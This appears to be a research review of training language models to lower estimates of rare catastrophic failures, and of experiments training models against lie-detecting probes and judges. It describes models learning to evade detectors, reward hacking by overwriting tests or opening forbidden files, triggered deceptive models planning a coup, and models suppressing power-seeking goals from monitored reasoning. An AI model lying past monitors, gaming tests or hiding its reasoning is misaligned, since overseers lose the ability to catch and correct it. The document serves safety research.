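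A similar earlier proposal, relaxed adversarial training, makes the attacker's task easier by no longer requiring it to find a complete catastrophic input. In the example of the model that waits until 2032, the attacker might only have to specify the internal state the model would be in if it were convinced that the year was 2032. Training would then target the model's behavior in that state, without anyone having to fake evidence of the date, such as newspapers. ARC expects its own estimation methods to be a form of relaxed adversarial training that uses a distribution in place of the input.

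Latent adversarial training applies this relaxation by attacking the model's internal values. The attacker runs the model on an ordinary input and alters the values at some layer to provoke bad behaviour. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite the change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier posts on the idea by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and Adam Jermyn in 2022. Later in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the technique made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. Wu and Hilton say the technique can work even when the search over inputs is hard, the same advantage they hope for from extrapolation.

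But latent adversarial training doesn't produce a probability. An altered internal state might correspond to a common input, an extremely rare one or none at all, so the developer may be training against states the model could never enter. A rare-failure estimate is meant to weight each danger by its probability. Impossible states are a problem for estimates too. ARC gives the example of a model that checks its own internal values for consistency. The check passes on every real input, but an estimator that allows for impossible combinations of values would predict that the check sometimes fails, and could then be arbitrarily wrong about what the model does.

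ARC has since tested training on estimates that involve no sampling. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the Gaussian version described above. Besides the mean and covariance, their estimator can track higher-order quantities that measure how far each layer's values depart from a Gaussian. They proved that, for simple networks with random weights that are wide enough for their depth, the method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

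The method did especially well on rare events. It used about as much computing power as drawing 5,695 samples, which would reveal little about events less likely than 1 in 5,695. For events a hundred times rarer than that, its typical error was under 30%, and it beat the alternatives until events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another random network by lowering its estimated average error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns. They expect the method to work poorly over a full training run unless it is changed. Penalty training requires both estimating a rare event and training on the estimate. The two experiments test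 these steps separately, and neither lowers the probability of a rare failure in a trained network.

### The case for training on the estimate

The main argument for penalty training is that there may be no other signal to train on. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that rare events give a model little to learn from directly because they seldom occur in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary training can therefore produce a model that ignores the danger, whereas training on a good estimate could produce one that avoids it far more reliably, even if the event has never happened. They expect this to matter most when conditions change after training and the dangerous event becomes more common.

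Measuring a risk reduces it only if the developer acts on the result. The developer can prevent the harm by not releasing the model, but then has no usable model and still doesn't know what to change.

The developer could train another model and test that, but random retraining may never produce a safe one, even if, as ARC assumes, some useful model never triggers C. If one training run in ten produced a safe model, the developer would need ten runs on average, which would be expensive. If the failure comes from something that all the runs share, such as the training data or a reward that deception helps to earn, the chance of success might be close to zero every time. The developer also learns very little from a rejection about how to do better, whereas the slope of the estimate, if it is accurate, shows how to change every parameter at every step.

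Training against an imperfect estimator can still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose training lowers the estimate a thousandfold but the true failure probability only tenfold. Relative to the true probability, the estimate is now a hundred times lower than before, but a model that would have caused a catastrophe every day causes one every ten days. A developer with no other way to reduce the risk might reasonably accept that trade-off, provided it doesn't cite the lower estimate as proof of safety. The argument fails if the true probability stays the same or rises, and the developer can't tell from the estimate alone whether that has happened.

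Adversarial training can already work on failures that a search can find, so penalty training has the most to offer for failures that no search finds. The available tools are weakest for these failures, whose probability has to be estimated by extrapolation or some other analysis of the model's internals. None of the experiments described here used such an estimator to lower the true rate of a rare failure in a trained language model.

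### ARC's 2026 plan

The plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on building a much better estimator, one that is "adversarially robust". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan, though its author stresses that he isn't speaking for the whole organisation. ARC would monitor a model's training, identify structure as it forms in the weights, and turn that structure into advice for the estimator. It would then use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure on the relevant inputs, and train the model until the estimate is "acceptably small".

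The plan therefore depends from the start on a robust estimator, which would have to stay accurate even on models that training has pushed towards the estimator's errors.

ARC believes this requires watching the model's training, because the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless, but an observer who had recorded each piece of structure as it appeared during training would still have the explanation. Under penalty training, that record would also have to include any structure that formed in response to the penalty.

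Much of this doesn't exist yet. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and has spent very little time on the kind of inputs real users provide. It has also done little recent work on the scoring function, which would define good and bad behaviour and so cover what C does in penalty training. C has to be robust as well, because training can lower even a perfectly accurate estimate by steering the model towards catastrophes that C doesn't recognise.

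## How the estimate can fall while the risk does not

An estimate can differ from the real risk for three reasons. The estimator can miscalculate how often C fires on inputs from D, C can mislabel outputs, and D can differ from the inputs the model receives after release. Each error can be expressed as a ratio:

real risk = P̂ × e × k × s.

The rate of catastrophes after release equals P̂ × e × k × s. P̂ is the estimate, and e is the rate at which C actually fires on D divided by P̂. k is the rate of actual catastrophes on D divided by the rate at which C fires there, and s is the rate of catastrophes after release divided by the rate on D. Penalty training lowers P̂, but the rate of catastrophes after release falls in proportion only if e × k × s stays the same. If P̂ falls a thousandfold while each ratio grows tenfold, that rate does not change.

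This can happen even if the model has no goals and no information about the estimate, because gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the training score.

### Errors in the estimator

Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions, as in ARC's example of three one-in-a-million conditions, gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent, and training could make them dependent.

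Suppose a catastrophe requires both A and B, and the estimator multiplies their rates.

| | Rate of A | Rate of B | Relationship | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | Independent | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| After training | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | Always occur together | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |

The estimate has fallen a hundredfold, but catastrophes are now ten times as common. At a billion queries a day, they have risen from 100,000 a day to a million.

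The true probability is the product of the two rates plus the covariance of A and B, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. This estimator omits the covariance, so training can increase it without increasing the penalty. A network could lower both rates by computing A and B from one shared feature that is active on one input in a thousand. The penalty would fall by the full amount for making each condition rarer, even though the two conditions would then always occur together.

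In this case, training creates the correlation inside the model, possibly after someone has checked the estimator and found it accurate. In Matolcsi's example of prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind, by contrast, the correlation comes from what people write, and training the model doesn't change it.

Ordinary testing would quickly reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand inputs, but the estimate can also fall while the risk rises when failures are much rarer. If A and B start out independent, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, and end up always occurring together with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the estimate falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² while the true probability of failure rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶. A run of 100,000 tests would miss this failure about nine times in ten.

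ARC gives an example of how modelling a network layer by layer, as its Gaussian version does, can fail. A complicated function h returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can detect. The first layer of a network receives x and outputs both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But the estimator keeps only a description of the values at each layer, not how the network computed them. It therefore treats the two answers as independent and estimates the probability of a 1 at 0.5.

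An error of a factor of two would rarely matter by itself, but such errors can multiply. A network could make thirty of these comparisons, each with a different function, and require all of them to match. They would always match, but the estimator would put the probability of that at about 10⁻⁹. If a catastrophe also needed a trigger that appears once in ten million inputs, its true probability would be 10⁻⁷ and the estimate about 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody has shown that gradient descent would build anything so contrived, but the penalty would favour it because each extra comparison halves the estimate without changing what the model does.

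ARC's remedy is to model all the layers together, so that the estimator can treat both answers as the same coin flip. The estimator must then either allow or exclude impossible combinations of internal values, and both choices cause problems. If it allows them, a model that checks its own values for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If it excludes them, the estimate is exact for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if one of those inputs causes a catastrophe. ARC considers a function that is equally likely to return 0 on all N possible inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them. If nobody can tell which, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N), but this estimator would generally have to return zero, which training cannot lower.

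Training also changes which networks the estimator has to handle. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas whose clauses each hold if at least one of three conditions is true. A random input satisfies a typical clause with probability 7/8. For a formula with 100 such clauses, multiplying these probabilities gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is exactly right on average for formulas picked at random. But if the same condition appears in all 100 clauses and is true on half of all inputs, at least half of all inputs satisfy the whole formula, while multiplication still gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

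Anyone who knew how the formula had been chosen would know not to treat it as random, and ARC wants to watch a model's training for the same reason. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for a network chosen by an adversary will probably also require access to the adversary's selection process. Penalty training makes a network more like one chosen by an adversary, because it selects the network partly for its low estimate.

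Existing accuracy tests can't show how serious this is, because they use models that were not trained against the estimator. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats Wu and Hilton's comparison with a new method and finds that Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which also relies on an independence assumption, mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest outputs. Overestimating is the safer error for a release decision, but this finding gives little reassurance about training, since the estimator in the A-and-B case was exactly right before training and a thousand times too low afterwards.

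Parulekar and Liu's own method moves samples of the model's internal values towards the failure in stages. Its estimates were less biased overall, but some were far too low. They attribute these underestimates mainly to a mismatch in the tails between the distribution the method assumes and the real one. For the estimators they compared, the spread of errors across target tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. An estimator can therefore be accurate for one failure and badly wrong for another in the same model. If training replaces a failure the estimator measures well with an equally common one it underestimates, the penalty falls but the risk stays the same. Parulekar and Liu advise treating their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees, and combining them with checks on real inputs.

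### Errors in the detector

Even a perfect estimator gives only the probability that C fires. After Mark Xu published his ARC article on tail risk, a reader suggested that running a weaker, trusted model over the outputs might already solve most of the problem. Xu replied that monitoring doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It lets the developer retrain the model after finding one, but there may be no safe action to fall back on at that moment.

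The reader accepted this but argued that if training against a monitor fails because the monitor isn't robust enough, penalty training should have the same weakness, since it also trains the model against a detector. Both the estimator and C would have to be robust. Xu agreed that C would need to be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe could be enough.

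A monitor C that caught only one catastrophe in a million might still be good enough for penalty training, though it would be almost useless as a monitor, because the estimator can estimate the probability that C fires without observing it fire. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in ten million, C would fire on one input in 10¹³. A good enough estimator could still detect that probability, and training could then lower it.

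ARC makes a similar argument about SmartVault, a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond using cameras that a thief might tamper with. Its developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. But even a skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts. ARC hopes that training SmartVault to minimise the estimated probability of detectable tampering would also teach it to prevent undetectable tampering.

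The argument works if the catastrophes C detects have the same cause as those it misses. Suppose an engineering assistant sometimes decides to build a doomsday device and then picks one of a million designs, only one of which C recognises. If training stops the assistant from deciding to build a device at all, it prevents every design from being used, and the estimate and the risk fall together.

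But training could instead remove only the design that C detects, without changing the assistant's decision to suggest a device. If the assistant suggests a device on one input in 10,000, C fires on one in 10¹⁰. Removing most uses of that design could reduce C's rate to one in 10¹³, while the assistant would still suggest a device on almost exactly one input in 10,000. The estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000 with almost no change in the risk.

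Which outcome is more likely depends partly on why C misses so many catastrophes. If C inspected outputs at random and caught every kind of catastrophe with the same probability, training could not lower its firing rate by removing only the kinds it recognises. The rate could fall only if catastrophes became rarer. A neural network with fixed weights is more likely to miss the same kinds every time. Gradient descent can then use C's response to find the features that make it fire and remove them from the model's outputs.

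Xu's condition does limit the gap between C's rate and the true rate of catastrophe. If every catastrophe has at least a one-in-a-million chance of setting off C, the true rate can't be more than a million times the rate at which C fires, however the model was trained. But to guarantee a true rate below 10⁻¹³, the developer would have to get C's rate below 10⁻¹⁹ and trust the estimator at that level. Wu and Hilton checked their estimators only down to about 10⁻⁹.

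No such limit exists if C has no chance of catching some catastrophes. ARC warns that a deceptive model could cause these catastrophes while appearing benign if it knew which ones they were. Under penalty training, the model wouldn't need to know this beforehand, because the penalty discourages only the catastrophes that C can catch. Those that remain are increasingly ones that C can't catch.

False alarms can also make training look more successful than it is. ARC points out that image classifiers can mislabel images altered to fool them, and that C might similarly mislabel harmless actions as catastrophes. Suppose C raises an alarm on one input in a million and only one alarm in 10,000 is real. Training could lower the estimate 10,000-fold by removing false alarms alone, without preventing any catastrophes. Wu and Hilton address false positives by defining catastrophe so strictly that a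 model could not meet the definition by accident.

ARC hopes to strengthen C with mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way of checking whether a model's output looks normal for the usual reasons. An action might look benign because it is benign or because M chose it to look that way, and ARC thinks it should be possible to tell these cases apart. It hasn't prioritised this work because it considers the estimator more likely to fail than the detector. Penalty training could make the cases harder to tell apart because it rewards the model for actions that look benign to C. Even a model that never chose to deceive anyone might look harmless partly because of that reward.

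A stronger C also makes estimation harder. If C reasons for 1,000 tokens and has 50 layers, a layer-by-layer estimator has to pass through 50,000 layers and can add error at each one. The reader doubted that methods designed for a single pass through a network could handle this. Xu thought the added difficulty was probably not too bad, because estimation through a single pass is already likely to be very hard.

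### Errors in the distribution

Christiano's example of a model that waits for the two prime factors of RSA-2048 is an extreme case of an error in D. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but no existing computer can find them. If someone eventually finds them, the model will recognise them and carry out a coup.

Even an attacker who understood this model perfectly couldn't write an input that triggers it, and choosing a distribution of inputs instead hardly helps. If each factor has 1,024 bits, there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. A distribution that picks one at random has roughly a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of finding a factor, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability under that distribution would be about that small.

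Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input the model might receive after release when looking for deceptive models. A distribution over all primes of this size meets that condition, but it gives the trigger far too little probability to be useful.

According to Matolcsi, training on such an estimate would be "lost in the noise" and unlikely to change the AI's plan. A linear penalty of 10⁻³⁰⁵ has no practical effect. A logarithmic penalty could in principle have an effect, but any realistic stopping threshold would switch it off at a probability hundreds of orders of magnitude higher. An attacker looking for the distribution with the highest estimate would also have no reason to choose one with an estimate this low.

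Keeping the estimate out of training doesn't solve the problem, because a developer who used it only for evaluation would get the same tiny number and might release the model. Most deployment distributions a developer could write down today would miss the trigger too, because it depends on a discovery nobody has made.

The trigger needn't involve cryptography. ARC suggests that a model might also rely on its own prediction of the future. ARC hopes to understand the distribution of future inputs as well as the AI does, so that the estimate accounts for any dangerous input the AI can predict. Matolcsi says in *Low Probability Estimation* that he knows of no proposed solution, but that relying entirely on mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid this problem. Such a detector could examine the model's behaviour when the trigger arrived, so nobody would have to predict it.

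Training can also make an accurate estimate misleading when D has more ordinary gaps. Suppose D contains only English prompts, and after release a model fails on English prompts at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per query and on prompts in other languages at a rate of 10⁻⁸. The estimate of 10⁻⁶ is almost exactly right. If training cuts the English failures to 10⁻¹² and leaves the others unchanged, the model is about a hundred times safer, but the estimate is now 10,000 times too low. Training could also lower the estimate without improving safety, by making a failure depend on a feature that is common after release but missing from D.

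### Which errors training makes worse

A developer who never trains on the estimate still has to deal with imperfect estimators, gaps in C and inputs missing from D. The RSA-2048 problem is equally serious with or without such training, and any catastrophe that C can't catch is missing from both a training penalty and a release test.

Training makes the problem worse because any change that makes the estimator understate the risk reduces the penalty. Without training, an independence assumption may make the estimate too high or too low, and in Parulekar and Liu's tests the estimate was mostly too high. Training can also shift the model's remaining failures towards those that C misses or that lie outside D. The closest evidence on how often this happens in practice comes from models trained against other safety detectors.

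A guaranteed upper bound would remove one of these problems. Some methods for testing image classifiers calculate the range of values that each part of a network could take when someone slightly alters the input. If training lowers such an upper bound on the rate at which C fires, the true rate must be below the new bound, although C and D could still be wrong. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer until the bound is too loose to be useful.

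Xu uses best guesses because he doesn't think guaranteed estimates are practical in general. He admits that this makes it hard to know whether the estimates are reasonable, especially when developers train against them.

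## What happened when models were trained against safety detectors

As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model to lower a rare-failure estimate. Wu and Hilton proposed doing so but tested their estimators only on fixed models, and Angell and colleagues present theirs as a tool for safety evaluation. The closest work is RePULSe, a method from Zhao and colleagues that samples a model's rare bad outputs and trains the model to produce them even less often. The researchers ran an automated attack on the trained models, using ten prompts held out of training. The attack seemed to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the researchers judged its success with the same reward model they had used in training.

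The other evidence comes from detectors that check one output at a time for fairly common faults, such as lying or cheating on a coding task. Some are probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as dishonesty from a model's internal activations. Others are judges, separate language models that evaluate the output. Because the faults are common, researchers can count them after training and see whether they became rarer or only harder to detect.

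In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a related effect called reward-model overoptimisation. When a model trains on a learned score for quality, the score can keep rising after the real quality has started to fall. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often limit this with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves further from where it started.

### A lie detector in the labelling process

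In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a developer who can afford careful labels for only a small part of the training data. They built about 65,000 examples, each containing background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the background. They fitted a probe to detect lies on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. Missed lies scored highest because Cundy and Gleave assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie they don't notice to a truthful answer.

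The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In GRPO, the model writes several answers, and training reinforces the ones that a reward model scores highest. The reward model was trained on the probe-assisted labels.

When a model was trained with GRPO against a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of its answers were lies. When the probe caught only 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. The lying rate rose abruptly as the probe became less sensitive, and models trained against probes that caught less than about 70% of lies lied in response to most questions. With DPO and a probe that caught 82% of lies, the trained model lied 15% of the time, and the lying rate rose only gradually as the probe became less sensitive.

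The point values show that the GRPO models learned to evade the probe. A lie earns 2 points if the probe misses it and loses 1 point if the probe catches it. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without adapting to it therefore averages 2 − 3t points. That beats the 1 point for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. The GRPO models switched to lying when the probe was catching about twice that share, so training must have steered them towards lies that the probe missed.

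Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and started with models already trained to be honest. They found no clear trend with size among models of one, three and eight billion parameters. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same probe sensitivity, which suggests that gaming gets worse as the training process learns the detector's mistakes more precisely.

### Penalties for cheating

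In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such penalties can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating.

Their own experiments use models that answer without written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. They ran each setup ten times with the training data in a different order. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in every run. It still did in most runs when they penalized each answer that a probe or judge flagged. The models trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at the real task than before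 training, and those trained with the probe slightly worse.

Wong and colleagues compared these detectors with artificial ones that correctly reported whether the model had cheated, except in a fixed share of cases chosen at random. Artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% detector, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A model could not raise its average score for cheating by cheating differently, because the detector's errors were random.

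In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire got much better results from penalties on another task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model could also succeed without opening the file, because the prompt gave a range and the target was always the lowest number in it.

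Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Subtracting an internal score for cheating from the reward nearly eliminated cheating and raised honest solutions to 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction in the model's internal values had no such effect, so the improvement came from the information in the score.

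The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles that none of the models had trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of attempts, and after ordinary reinforcement learning on the number puzzle it did so in 99%. The models trained with the penalty did so in at most 0.4%.

### Harmful answers and invented facts

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes as the only source of safety training, with a KL penalty. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations for harmfulness, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to lower the score.

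When the probe stayed fixed, its score fell but the answers remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful and the models kept most of their general ability. The trained models rarely refused, and often treated a harmful request as harmless. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. In a separate experiment, the method made Qwen3-14B more honest on a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

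Fel and colleagues reran this method on the same two harmful models and compared it with one that rewards harmless text. In the second method, a frozen copy of the original model reads the trained model's answers, and the copy's internal values supply the score, so training can improve the score only by changing the answers. The table's last column gives the probability that a probe fitted before training ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

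| Model | Training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | Frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models also refused more safe requests. The 80% for Mistral is the lowest share the researchers allowed when choosing which version of each model to report. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score as harmless but are unhelpful. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

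In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also took rewards from a frozen copy of the model. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct claims that probes had flagged as probably false. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place. The rest came from running the probes alongside the finished model, so that it could correct flagged claims, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the same kind of monitoring and no training, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. The study is therefore better evidence for monitoring with probes than for training on them.

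### Conditions that favoured improvement or gaming

To be useful in training, a detector has to catch most of the bad behaviour. Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%, and Wong and colleagues found that small or rarely applied penalties did not reduce cheating. As the detector's share of the reward grew, cheating became less common, but the probe's scores became less trustworthy. With the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

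A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues tested four judges that were about equally accurate before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. On a task of writing short biographies, a probe caught 68% of the bad examples it had been fitted on but only about 30% of the bad answers that emerged during training.

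Keeping the model close to its starting point with a KL penalty also helped. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO with a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty could bring the model's lying rate close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference for DPO.

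DPO probably produced lower lying rates because its training answers came from other models. Under GRPO, the model tries several answers to the same question and learns which ones get past the detector. A model trained with DPO sees only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes the detector's mistakes much harder to learn.

Freezing the detector failed for Libon and colleagues and worked well for Fel and colleagues, but the two groups froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, which read the internal values of a model still being trained, so gradient descent could change those values directly. Fel and colleagues froze both the probe and the model it read, so only the text could change.

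Fel and colleagues isolated this difference in the number puzzle by applying the same penalty in two ways. In one version, gradient descent could lower the score by changing the model's internal values directly. In the other, the score only affected which answers the training reinforced. Cheating nearly disappeared in both versions, but the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% in the first and only to between 87% and 90% in the second. Updating the probe during training did not preserve the original probe's accuracy either, though a newly fitted probe could still detect cheating.

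Models can learn to game a probe even when its score is used only to choose which answers to reinforce. This happened when Wong and colleagues trained models with ordinary reward penalties. Removing flagged answers from the training data kept the probe's scores reliable, but some models still cheated in ways the probe had never been able to catch. In the number puzzle, removing the attempts that opened the file prevented cheating in only one run out of three.

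Penalties may have worked much better in the number puzzle than on the programming problems because the puzzle was easier to solve honestly. It had an honest strategy that worked almost every time, while Qwen3-4B initially solved only 20% of the programming problems it was trained on. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, raising that figure to 49%, the model cheated in 60% of the runs without a detector, down from 100%.

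They then combined a more sensitive threshold and easier problems with either a stronger judge or a probe that removed flagged answers. On medical questions, this made models agree with patients' wrong diagnoses 22 to 23 percentage points less often than models trained with no detector, and about as often as models trained without the loophole. On the biographies, the improved judge lowered the rate of bad answers by 86 points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9.

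### What carries over to rare-failure estimates

The catastrophe detector C also labels individual outputs, so these results apply most directly to C. They count against Mark Xu's suggestion that C might need only a one-in-a-million chance of catching each catastrophe, because Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie even when the probe caught more than half of all lies. However, in their experiment an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth. A catastrophic output may earn no extra reward on the training task, which would make training less likely to preserve it. The results are more informative about failures that raise the model's score, such as cheating.

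This evidence applies less directly to the estimator. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models constantly produced bad outputs and got feedback on which ones the detector had missed. A model that fails once in a billion uses gets almost no such feedback in ordinary training, so it has little chance to learn which failures go undetected. Importance sampling weakens this protection because it is designed to produce failures, and training may then remove only the failures it produced.

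Activation extrapolation raises a different concern because its estimate depends on the model's activations. Gradient descent lowers the estimate by changing those activations directly, as it did when Libon and colleagues' fixed probes failed and when Fel and colleagues' original probe lost most of its accuracy. The detector experiments therefore give more reason to expect gaming with extrapolation than with the other kind of estimator.

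Frequent updates made the probes much more useful in training, but estimates of rare failures are harder to update this way. Libon and colleagues updated their probes with 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, whereas a developer may have no examples of a rare failure. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a new bell curve each time it runs, but only to harmless samples, which can't show whether the curve is accurate far from the average.

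A KL penalty would also give much less protection against an increase in rare failures. If a model goes from lying 5% of the time to lying 90% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting model must be at least 2.4. If the rate of a rare failure rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the divergence can be as small as 0.000006, about 400,000 times less. A penalty strong enough to keep a model honest could therefore do almost nothing to prevent a thousandfold increase in a rare failure. It would help only if gaming the estimate also changed the model's ordinary answers.

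One of Fel and colleagues' experiments is more encouraging, because it dealt with a fault that was almost invisible in individual training examples. DPO training made the OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, yet a judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data. Removing suspicious examples or penalising individual answers helped little more than training the model less would have.

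The researchers then penalised the model for letting an internal direction associated with sycophancy affect its preference between two answers. Sycophancy stayed at its original level, and the model kept the gains in general ability from training. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Training on a model's internals can therefore prevent a fault even when the training data contain hardly any examples of it. But the researchers could find the internal direction only because they knew what sycophantic answers look like, and they could easily provoke the fault to check that the method had worked.

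Every result described here depends on measuring how often the model actually fails. Cundy and Gleave needed only 100 prompts to distinguish a model that lied in 8% of its answers from one that lied in 93%. Checking for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ in the same way would take about 30 million test runs.

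## Keeping the estimate for evaluation only

A developer can avoid rewarding a model for the estimator's mistakes by never training on the estimate. Some AI safety researchers defend a more general norm that developers should not optimise a model against the measurements they use to judge whether it is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls breaking this norm "the most forbidden technique".

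Defenders of the norm argue that a measurement kept out of training can still reveal a failure, because training has not rewarded the model for hiding failures from that measurement. They also worry that a measurement spoiled by training may be impossible to replace. Both arguments seem especially strong for rare-failure estimates, because the failures are too rare to count directly and a developer might never learn that training had spoiled the estimator.

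However, no AI company appears to have published a rule about rare-failure estimates. The norm comes from work on other measurements, mainly the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

### How developers protect written reasoning

This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company tries not to supervise its models' chain of thought because a model rewarded only for the results of its reasoning has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. Pachocki adds that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how alignment training carries over to new situations, so he considers the ability to check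 whether the training worked arguably more important than the training techniques.

OpenAI turned this rule into a guideline in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends that automated graders, which score a model's work during reinforcement learning, not be given the chain of thought. It also recommends that graders penalise attempts to hack the test environment. OpenAI thus trains against bad behaviour visible in the model's actions and tries to keep the model's reasoning as separate evidence. A developer could treat rare failures the same way, by training on the failures that testers find and keeping the estimate for evaluation.

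Developers have broken the rule by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught it. At an 8% error rate, the chance of missing it in 100 samples is only about 1 in 4,000. But a previous error had affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

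OpenAI made a similar mistake, which it found after building a system to detect such errors automatically. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's overall measure of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant.

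The reviewer still worries about rare events. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning such goals while the overall measure stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. A developer looking for rare failures depends on this sort of evidence, and an average over many transcripts would not show that it had disappeared.

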